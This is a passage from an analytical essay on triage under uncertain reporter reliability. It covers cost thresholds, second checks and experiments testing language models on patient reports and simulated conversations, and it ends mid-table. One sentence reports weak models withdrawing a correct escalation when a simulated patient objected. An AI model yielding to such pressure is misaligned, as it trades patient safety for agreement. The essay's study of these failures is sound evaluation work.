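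and the system should escalate. The same words warrant different actions because they are weaker evidence when the novice says them. With these costs, the dividing line is a sensitivity of about 66%. A report of no danger sign is enough to let the patient wait if the nurse is better than that, and not if she is worse.

When the novice does report a danger sign, the risk is 24%, so the system escalates those cases too. All her patients therefore go to the doctor, whatever she reports. It would be better to find out more before deciding.

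### What a second look is worth

Suppose a second, equally skilled novice examines the patient without seeing the first report. If she also finds no danger sign, the risk falls to 1.03% and the patient can wait. If she finds one, the risk rises to 12.3%. The second examination is useful because its result can change the decision.

Suppose novices see 1,000 patients and report no danger sign in 875, of whom 20 are emergencies. Escalating all 875 means 855 needless escalations. If a second novice looks at them instead, she catches 12 of the 20 emergencies and raises about 86 false alarms. The 8 emergencies she misses are as bad as 400 needless escalations, so the total is equivalent to about 486. The second look therefore saves 0.42 of a needless escalation for each of the 875 patients, and it is worthwhile if it costs the department less than that. Sending an experienced nurse instead of the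 second novice would save 0.82, so the department could pay almost twice as much for her time.

A second look can also do harm by delaying treatment. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites an estimate that mortality from sepsis rises by about 8% with each hour that treatment is late. Suppose a missed emergency goes unnoticed for four hours and the harm grows steadily over that time. In each emergency, waiting 15 minutes for the second nurse then does a sixteenth of the harm of a miss, which is equivalent to about 3 needless escalations. Only 2.29% of these patients are emergencies, so the average harm is equivalent to 0.07 needless escalations per patient, and the saving from a second look drops from 0.42 to 0.35. If the second nurse took more than about an hour and a half to arrive, it would be better to escalate straight away, even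 without counting the use of her time.

A leaking roof can wait a day with almost no harm, so the survey programme should nearly always send a second surveyor before it brings in an expert. The councillor's address does more harm the longer it stays up, but the platform can hide the post while it asks the user what was wrong with it.

Pauker and Kassirer also showed that the option of a further test splits the single threshold in two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. The clinician should rule the disease out below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test in between. If a second look by a novice is a tenth as bad as a needless escalation and causes no delay, the thresholds in the triage example are 0.66% and 3.8%. A negative report from the experienced nurse leaves a risk of 0.29%, which is below both thresholds, while one from the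 novice leaves 2.29%, which is between them. Two independent negatives from novices leave 1.03%, so a third look would still be worthwhile. A third negative would lower the risk to 0.46%, and the system could stop asking for more reports.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar policy for combining cheap AI judgments with expensive human ones. It pays for a human check only where the AI's judgment leaves enough doubt. In simulations, the policy cost up to 36% less than using only the AI or only humans, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. However, the policy is designed to decide whether the share of faulty items in a whole population is too high, so the 36% figure is weak evidence of how much it would save on individual patients.

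### Second looks that repeat the first

If the second nurse reads the first nurse's note and agrees with it, the risk is still 2.29%. In practice, double-checks are often no more independent than this. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required medicine checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse's words or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 drug errors that a double-check could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 in which the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

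In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses on children's wards gave practical reasons for skipping full checks. They lacked the staff and the time, and a full check seemed pointless for a dose that had been right three shifts in a row.

A partly independent check still has some value. In the example, a second negative makes it safe to wait if fewer than about 72% of second checks merely repeat the first answer. A hospital can estimate that share by giving both nurses some written cases where the first answer is deliberately wrong.

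The same problem arises when the system asks the same nurse another question. If it asks "Are you sure there are no danger signs?", she can simply repeat herself. If it asks "How many breaths did you count, and over how many seconds?" and she never counted, she would need to go back to the patient to answer.

### Whether the experts can cope

A department with many novices might end up sending nearly everyone to its doctors. Suppose it sees 1,000 patients, with experienced nurses taking half and novices taking the other half. The table gives losses in units of one needless escalation. The last row includes 438 second looks at 0.1 each.

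| Policy | Cases sent to experts | Emergencies missed, out of 50 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate only reported danger signs | 134 | 11.3 | 658 |
| Apply the 2.0% threshold | 571 | 1.3 | 585 |
| Apply the threshold, with room for 200 cases | 200 | 9.7 | 647 |
| Send a second novice when the first reports no sign | 183 | 5.3 | 444 |

The objection is right about the volume of escalations. The threshold more than quadruples it, and the department sends 44 more patients to a doctor for each additional emergency it finds. If a missed emergency counts as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, the threshold is only just worth using.

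*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit on careful review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. At ten minutes each, 571 cases take 95 hours. If the doctors have only 33 hours, they can see 200 patients, and the cost threshold alone can no longer decide every case. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that can be made independently from those that allocate a fixed number of places. With fixed places, the department should rank patients by risk. It would take all 134 with a reported danger sign, then fill the last 66 places from the 438 whom novices had passed as safe. Second looks would miss about four fewer emergencies within the same limit on doctors' time.

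A limit on escalations can also leave one kind of case with no protection. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulated warning system for nine symptoms. With a 10% alarm rate for each symptom, 35.7% of treatments had at least one alarm. A single risk threshold of 41% brought the overall rate down to 10%, but the system then gave no alarms for anxiety or nausea. Similarly, a triage department that fills every review place with reported danger signs would never check a report of no sign. It should probably reserve a few places for a random sample of those reports, which would also show how often its nurses miss something.

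Experts may also become less careful as they receive more cases. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. In the triage example, if the extra patients caused the doctors to overlook just 3% of the emergencies sent to them, the threshold would lose its whole advantage over escalating only reported danger signs.

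Most of the evidence on overload in hospitals concerns automatic alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms or switching them off. Clinicians override more than 90% of drug alerts in some systems, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. But an override may be the right response to a useless alert, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, so the override rate alone does not measure alert fatigue.

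*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested possible causes of the overrides, using about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, and responses to new reminders did not decline over the following months. The study was observational, and clinicians who get more reminders may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a department should worry less about total caseload than about sending a doctor several weak warnings on one patient.

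Ancker and colleagues compared yearly workloads, so they could not see whether people tire during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that people do. Their system counts the cases an expert has already handled and uses that count when deciding whether to send another. On image-recognition tasks, sharing the work this way was more accurate than leaving it all to either the AI or the expert. But the expert was simulated. In one version, the expert's accuracy rises to 95% and then declines towards 50%, and nobody knows whether triage doctors follow any such curve.

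### When reliability is itself uncertain

The two nurses' error rates were known exactly, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose a new nurse reports no danger sign. Her specificity is 0.90, but her sensitivity could be 0.95 or 0.60. The expected losses, again measured in needless escalations, are as follows.

| Her true sensitivity | Cost of waiting | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
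| 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.98 |

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares three ways to choose in such a situation, and here they disagree.

*Averaging* requires a probability for each possibility. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the nurse's average sensitivity is 0.775 and the remaining risk is 1.30%, so the patient waits. The average is enough for a single report, but not for two independent looks by the same nurse, because if she was weak the first time, she is weak the second time too. Using the average twice would give a risk of 0.33% after two negatives, but the actual risk is 0.53%.

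*Maximin* chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst-case loss is 1.14 for waiting and 1.00 for escalating, so the system escalates. The result depends heavily on which possibilities count as plausible. If the nurse might be entering "no danger sign" without looking, then in the worst case her report gives no information and the risk is still 5%, so the system would ignore every new nurse's reports.

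*Minimax regret* measures how much worse each action is than the best one available in the same situation, and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Waiting has a regret of 0.17 if she is weak, and escalating has a regret of 0.85 if she is good, so the rule favors waiting. Manski also shows that, under this rule, a planner who can treat some people one way and some the other should split them. In this example, the system would escalate about 16% of such reports at random. The doctors' findings on those reports would then be a fair sample for estimating how good she is.

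*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) uses minimax regret because the worst-case rule leads a decision-maker to ignore the data. In one example, a decision-maker faces a yes-or-no question with even odds and gets one signal, which might be anything from worthless to perfect. After a "yes", the right belief would be 50% if the signal is worthless and 100% if it is perfect, so believing 75% minimizes the largest possible error. With many signals of the same quality, a learner who uses minimax regret eventually finds the truth, as long as the signals carry some information. But she learns more slowly than someone who knew their quality, and once she has a lot of evidence, she always treats it as weaker than it is.

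Byun and Wilder (2026) suggest another cautious rule in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They study a person who receives advice from an AI of unknown quality, but the reasoning also works with the roles reversed. The decision-maker starts with the choice she would make without the advice, and changes it only if doing so is better for every level of quality she considers possible. Without a report, the system would escalate, because the 5% risk is above the 2.0% threshold. The new nurse's report leaves a risk between 0.29% and 2.29%, which may still be above the threshold, so the system still escalates. Once it has enough evidence that her sensitivity is above 66%, it can rely on her.

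Byun and Wilder prove that their rule does at least as well as ignoring the advice, provided that the two sources' errors don't coincide too much. In their tests on real forecasts, people's errors were positively correlated with language models' errors. The correlation reached 0.96 in one set of questions, where combining the two sources' forecasts brought little or no gain. A triage model that gets most of its information from the nurse will share many of her errors.

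Averaging seems the best default where the hospital has records of similar nurses, because it uses everything known about them and keeps one remote possibility from determining the decision. But it is sensitive to the prior. A new nurse who has caught one emergency in three gets an estimated sensitivity of 53%, 67% or 96% under the three priors compared earlier. Her patients' wait depends on whether the estimate is above or below 66%, so with this little evidence, the choice of prior determines whether they wait. Second looks are especially valuable for new nurses because they protect the patient and also provide evidence about the nurse's reliability. Ham and colleagues handle an AI judge with unknown error rates in a similar way. They first have humans check a pilot sample of its judgments, then allow a margin for the error in the resulting estimates.

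### The case for a fixed rule

Many hospitals use *red flags*, signs that trigger escalation no matter who reports them. Staff can remember these rules, and auditors can check them. Two patients with the same report get the same response. The rules don't use personal reliability scores, so errors in such scores can't affect the response, as they could if nurses who copy each other were given perfect scores.

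But a red flag works only if somebody records it. The junior nurse entered a breathing rate of 18 without counting, so no rule about fast breathing would have helped the coughing man. Fixed rules can also produce too many alerts. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where the automatic sepsis alert fired more than twice as often as desirable. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. The system also sent repeat alerts when nurses had not completed its follow-up form properly.

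In the triage example, the system can combine the two approaches. It should escalate every reported danger sign, as a fixed rule would, because the 5% base rate is already above the threshold and a report from anyone who does better than chance raises the estimated risk further. It should use reliability only to decide what to do when a nurse reports no danger sign.

This stops working when emergencies are rare or reporters raise many false alarms. If only 0.5% of cases were emergencies, a danger sign reported by someone with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70 would raise the risk to only 1.0%, which is below the threshold. Platforms often face this problem because most posts break no rules and some users flag posts in bad faith, so they have more reason to consider who raised the flag.

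### Who sets the cost ratio

The ratio of 50 is a value judgement, so data on nurses cannot supply it. In Manski's division of labour, society decides what counts as a good outcome and researchers establish what might be true. In a hospital, the department pays for needless escalations and the patient suffers from a miss, so neither should set the ratio alone. A public body or a hospital board that includes patients could set and publish it.

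Medicine has no agreed way to set a treatment threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that the original threshold model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the threshold, which varies with the severity of the illness and the weight clinicians and patients give to each risk. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where men differ greatly in how they weigh the side effects of unnecessary treatment against a missed cancer.

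The software will apply some ratio between the seriousness of the two mistakes even if nobody chooses one. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms use a probability of 50% as the cutoff for decisions, which treats both mistakes as equally serious. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy also treats them as equally serious. Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three machine learning conferences they examined.

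The exact number matters more for some reports than for others. The table shows how many times worse a miss must be than a needless escalation before the system should escalate.

| Information available | Remaining risk | Escalate if a miss is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 5% | 19 |
| A novice reports no danger sign | 2.29% | 43 |
| Two novices independently report none | 1.03% | 96 |
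| An experienced nurse reports none | 0.29% | 342 |

At any ratio between 43 and 342, the two nurses' identical reports call for different actions, so that conclusion holds even if people disagree considerably about values. At a ratio of 50, the decision to escalate after a novice's report is much less secure. A board that chose a ratio of 40 would let those patients wait, and so would one that kept 50 but found that emergencies were 4% of cases instead of 5%.

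## Experiments on what is lost between the case and the model

The two nurses' error rates in the triage example were made up. Controlled experiments can measure how much decisions worsen when a reporter relays the facts, but most tests of medical AI leave the reporter out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this omission the "preformulation gap." The tests begin after somebody has turned the patient's story into a tidy case, so a high score is no evidence that the model could have worked from the original story.

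### Members of the public as reporters

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) put real people between the case and the model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

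When the researchers gave the models the full scenario and the questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing so. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

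The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which helps to locate the loss.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Right course of action from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 31 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Bad input can explain only the first drop, which is at most about half of the total loss. The second arose because participants did not take up relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants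 listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Even the 29 points have several causes, one of which is that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other 9, the missing information apparently never came out. If the same share (30%) held for the whole study, omissions could account for all of the 29 points. But with so few conversations, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%, and a model can sometimes guess the condition from incomplete information.

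The models also misinterpreted what participants told them. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model's response focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Participants also asked narrower questions than the researchers, who had asked outright for the possible conditions. Somebody who types "Could this be related to stress?" may get an answer about stress.

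A perfect reporter would have helped less with choosing the course of action. GPT-4o chose wrongly in about 35% of runs even when given the full scenario, so those errors came from the model.

Unlike most reporters, the participants could not fail to notice a symptom or measure it badly, because the scenario listed the symptoms for them. They lost information only when selecting, recording or wording it. One participant held information back on purpose to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

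Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using three models that are now obsolete. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. There seems to be no published repeat of the study with people using 2026 models. The registry entry *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a larger trial of 6,360 participants that compares AI assistance with ordinary internet searches. The trial ended in July 2025, so its results will not cover current models either. The evidence on newer models comes mainly from simulated patients.

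### Simulated patients and real ones

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients, which are cheap, can stand in for human participants. They replaced each participant with a language model given the scenario and told to act as the patient, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human participants.

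The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard, so researchers could not correct for the gap between simulated and real results by subtracting a fixed amount. If simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another at choosing the course of action, real participants did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated and real results were unrelated. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten attempts at the course of action were right or all ten were wrong.

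More recent simulations try to add variety. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, gave each simulated patient one of six personalities: cooperative, anxious, terse, stoic, sceptical or confused. Clinicians rated the realism of the conversations at 4.78 out of 5. This suggests that the wording is realistic, but a realistic conversation can still be a bad predictor of how real patients would fare. Testing that requires a side-by-side comparison like the one by Bean and colleagues.

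Simulation is better suited to studying the effect of the reporter's manner, because researchers can vary how the same case is reported and still know the truth. *BayesBench* (2026) did this with simulated patients who reported their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. A system that accounted for the reporter would discount alarming reports from patients who exaggerate, and take mild complaints more seriously when they come from patients who play their symptoms down. The models did not reliably adjust their judgement of urgency to the reporting style they had inferred. A model may therefore be able to estimate a reporter's reliability but fail to act on the estimate.

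In PatientAgentBench, terse, stoic and sceptical patients caused the largest drops in triage quality. GPT-5.5's average triage score varied by 0.79 points on a five-point scale depending on the patient's personality. This was nearly as large as the 0.94-point difference between GPT-5.5 and the weakest of the ten models, averaged over all patients.

### A nurse's record and a nurse's conversation

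Bean's participants were untrained and described themselves, whereas in an emergency department a nurse asks the questions and writes the record. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models the same cases in two forms: the completed record of an emergency visit, with the complaint, symptoms and vital signs, and a conversation between a nurse and the patient, which a language model had written from that record. The models read progressively longer portions of each of the 425 conversations, starting with the first four turns, and rated the urgency from 1 to 5 after each portion.

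The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. The models ran with reasoning mode off in every column except the last.

| Model | Completed record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, reasoning on |
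|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

All six models did much worse when given the conversation than when given the record. Giving them more of the conversation did not help, and the two Qwen models' scores fell by more than chance would explain. These tests were run with reasoning mode off, but turning it on lowered every model's score on the whole conversation.

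Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, which comes up in the first four turns. Deleting those turns lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by up to 0.21, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. I find this evidence weaker than it looks, because by the end of the conversation deleting the opening lowered agreement by only 0.01 to 0.09. The models must have got most of the same information from later turns. I find it more telling that the four open-weight models gave the correct level less and less probability as the conversation added facts.

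Three clinicians then read 50 of the same simulated conversations. At each checkpoint they could, like the models, choose a level or wait for more of the conversation. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models. Their agreement with the correct levels was between 0.89 and 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model, though they had only three months to two years of experience in emergency departments.

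The clinicians read the same conversation and got nearly everything right, so it must have contained the necessary information. The models therefore made mistakes despite having that information. In Bean's transcripts, by contrast, the facts often never reached the model.

The clinicians' scores seem suspiciously high, given that the Swiss triage nurses seemed far less accurate on written cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, because kappa gives credit for near misses. But the language model that wrote the conversations worked from cases with a known urgency level, and it may have made the signs plainer than a real patient would. That would inflate the clinicians' scores, though it would also make the models' low scores harder to excuse.

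There is a better reason to doubt the size of the drop. Srirag and colleagues also had two experienced clinicians write 50 conversations. After the whole conversation, the models' agreement on these was between 0.48 and 0.63, much closer to their agreement on completed records. The clinicians' conversations covered different cases, and with only 50 of them, most of the scores could be off by around 0.2. Even so, part of the drop may come from the way language models write dialogue. Reading past the opening still gave the models no clear improvement.

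Every model rated the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were, at every checkpoint and in both sets of conversations. Heerschap and colleagues found the same problem with completed records, so it does not depend on the form of the input. The better of their two tools rated 67.1% of level 1 patients as less urgent than they were, almost always by one level. Better reporting would not fix this. Neither would a vote among several models, because the six models agreed with each other on the simulated conversations (0.71 to 0.73 on average) far more than with the correct answers, which suggests they make many of the same mistakes.

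### What the nurse adds

Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high with the nurse's record as with the whole conversation. It appears to help a model a lot when a nurse writes a record, reducing about 20 turns of talk to a few fields, dropping what doesn't matter and giving each measurement its own place.

It is hard to tell how much is lost, because the correct urgency level and the record probably come from the same nurse. If she decides that a patient is urgent and then writes a note to match, a model that reads the note may be reproducing her judgement instead of assessing the case independently. This is less of a problem when the model reads a conversation, which contains less of her judgement.

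A model might condense the conversation itself, as the nurse does. In one prompt, Srirag and colleagues told the models to extract the vital signs, red flags and medical history before applying the triage rules. Given the whole simulated conversation, all six models scored lower with this prompt than without it. The models had trouble weighing the facts rather than finding them. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list red flags, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 per level 1 conversation and 1.8 per level 5 conversation. A stricter test would have one model write a nurse-style record and a second model judge the case from that record alone.

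The nurse also chooses the questions, but this experiment could not measure the value of that choice because the models only read a conversation that someone else had led. *MentalHospital* (2026) had models and people interview the same kind of virtual psychiatric patient. Human experts scored 4.25 for interviewing professionalism, which reflects how efficiently they gathered relevant information, while the best models scored 3.72. The best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 compared with 2.54) and for expressing empathy. On the study's objective measures, however, even medical trainees scored well above the strongest medical model. If this pattern holds elsewhere, hospitals that divide work between a nurse and a model should be cautious about letting the model conduct the interview.

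### When the model should have asked

A model that receives an incomplete report can still ask for the rest. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models do so when they should. GPT-5.5 rewrote medical dialogues and consultations, with human review, so that the patient discloses the facts in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. If a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the model should ask for more information, because the cause could be a skipped meal or a stroke.

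When asking for more information was the right step, the models did so in 19.0% of their responses, and in 33.5% after a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before they knew enough. With the instruction, accuracy on the public test cases was 58.4% over all stages and 73.9% at the last stage, when the patient had disclosed everything. The last stage has a different mix of right answers, so the added information does not explain the whole gap, but the models were clearly better at judging a complete report than at recognising an incomplete one.

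Asking a question is a very easy way to check a case again, but the instruction seems mainly to have lowered the models' threshold for recommending care. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend professional care in 5.5% of the cases that needed it, down from 23.3%. But it also recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where it should have asked a question or advised self-care, up from 43.1%.

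The 33.5% probably understates how often the models ask something. Hua and colleagues assigned one action to each response, so a response that gives advice and then asks a question may count as advice. GPT-5.5's reply to the dizzy user did contain good questions, but they came at the end, after self-care tips and a long list of emergency signs, where a dizzy person could easily miss them. The researchers also capped responses at 300 tokens, or about 225 words, which could cut off a closing question. They estimate that the cap may have affected 4.0% of responses with the instruction and 14.3% without it. GPT-5.5 classified the responses; one human reviewer agreed with it on 95% of a sample and another on 85%.

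PatientAgentBench tested the same skill in longer conversations, where the model also had tools for booking appointments and refilling prescriptions. The model could see the patient's record but had to find out through conversation why the patient had come. Each of ten models handled 1,200 scenarios. Triage was adequate in 32% of conversations for the weakest models and 88% for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.8. The models' main fault was recommending a level of care without first asking enough clinical questions.

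Even the weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worst with routine requests from patients who had complicated conditions. For example, a model might process a refill request without anyone finding out that the patient has been getting worse. A generally capable model could still triage poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled clinical safety adequately in 94% of conversations but triage in only 36%. Some of the weakest models asked enough questions to escalate correctly, then withdrew the escalation when the patient objected.

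The scores come from two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were also the two highest-ranked models. Vatanparvar and colleagues compared them with clinicians on 75 conversations. The judges came within one point of the clinicians' average on triage in 84% of cases, and were about half a point stricter overall. This makes it unlikely that the problem is an artifact of the AI scoring, although it doesn't rule out some bias in the ranking towards the judges' own results.

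Better instructions can help a lot. When the Amazon team added clinical screening and safety principles to a model's instructions, nearly 99% of conversations passed on every dimension. The team had derived those principles from the benchmark's own results, so part of the gain comes from tailoring the instructions to the test. The result still suggests that current models can ask but often don't by default, and that CARE-Bench's short instruction was too vague to change this. A system with such instructions might have asked the nurse whether the coughing man was confused. Whether she would have gone back to check depends on how people behave, which trials of guided questions can measure better.

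### Real patients and trained staff

Written cases make a test repeatable, but their format affects the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the ChatGPT Health test with five other models. The models were right in 63.6% of cases when the cases were written as exam questions and in 70.1% when they were written like messages from patients, although nobody's reliability had changed. Format could also affect Srirag's comparison, since a record and a conversation differ in form as well as in who selected the facts.

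People playing patients also know less than real patients in some ways and more in others. Bean's participants could not press on their stomach to see where it hurt, or answer a question that the scenario did not cover. But the scenario described their symptoms clearly, whereas a confused man may not know that he is confused. The participants were also not in pain or afraid. Fear might make a real patient describe everything or forget much of it, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased. Relatives, who often do part of the reporting, were not included.

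None of these experiments had working nurses report a case to a model. Bean's reporters were members of the public, and the nurses in Srirag's conversations were scripted characters. A working nurse knows better than a layperson which symptoms matter, but she is also in a hurry, writes for her colleagues and has compulsory fields to fill in, and these pressures produce their own errors. A simulated reporter who works from a correct record will leave things out, but has no reason to enter a breathing rate of 18 that nobody counted. The experiments therefore measure omission and wording fairly well, but provide little evidence about mismeasurement or invention.

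A hospital also cannot take their percentages as its own error rates, because a real waiting room has a different mix of patients. Srirag's conversations contain about as many patients at level 1 as at level 5, and two-thirds of the PatientAgentBench scenarios are deliberately complicated. To measure what staff add or lose in a real waiting room, researchers would need several nurses to report the same patients to the same system, while an independent observer recorded what each nurse could have seen. The Dutch home visits had such an observer, but only for one sign.

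## Experiments on how wording and source sway the model

A report can contain every relevant fact and still mislead a model, because the model also reads the layout, the comments around the facts, and any description of the person reporting.

### A relative's reassurance

OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy and colleagues began the experiment in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They submitted each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions combined four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient faced an obstacle to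 getting care, and whether the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

Three physicians set the correct levels, accepting only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, the borderline cases. The family's comment made the advice less stable in the borderline cases. Without the comment, 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) differed from the answer to the basic version of the case, compared with 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. This is an increase of 10 percentage points, but the study highlights an odds ratio of 11.7.

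The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The odds of a change were 8/232 without the comment and 32/208 with it, a ratio of only 4.5. The published ratio of 11.7 is higher because it compares responses to the same case, and some cases are much easier to sway than others. Suppose the advice has a 1% chance of changing in one case and a 50% chance in another. An odds ratio of 11.7 would raise these chances to about 11% and 92%. The average chance would rise from 25.5% to 51%, an odds ratio of just 3.1. The true ratio in the experiment could plausibly be anything from 3.7 to 36.6.

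The 11.7 covers changes towards both more and less urgent advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that about half of the changes, 21 of 40, were towards less urgent care. Most of the changes were harmless by the physicians' standard, since only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the under-triage rate in the study's supplement was 17.9% without the comment and 13.4% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a dismissive relative makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

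The study also found no significant effect of race or gender, but it was too small to rule one out. Black patients' odds of under-triage could have been anywhere from half to 7.5 times those of white patients.

Adding irrelevant facts had a more worrying effect. In one scenario, a patient was thinking about suicide and had a method in mind. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. In another scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses with the results and in 7 without them. Normal blood tests don't show whether someone is suicidal, so a hospital that automatically attaches every available result to a report could change the response for no good reason.

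### What the emergency figure measures

News coverage focused on a different result, that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack (28 of the 33) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a later test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the 16 experimental conditions barely changed the answers, so the experiment did not amount to 960 separate tests.

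An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the format in *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), telling Medical Economics that the company had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that real users would be unlikely to get better results, because complete, tidy vignettes are the best case. But their prompt told the tool to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first, so it could not ask questions to correct a poor report.

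In the second part of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 60 vignettes in four formats meant to contain the same facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
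|---|---|---|---|
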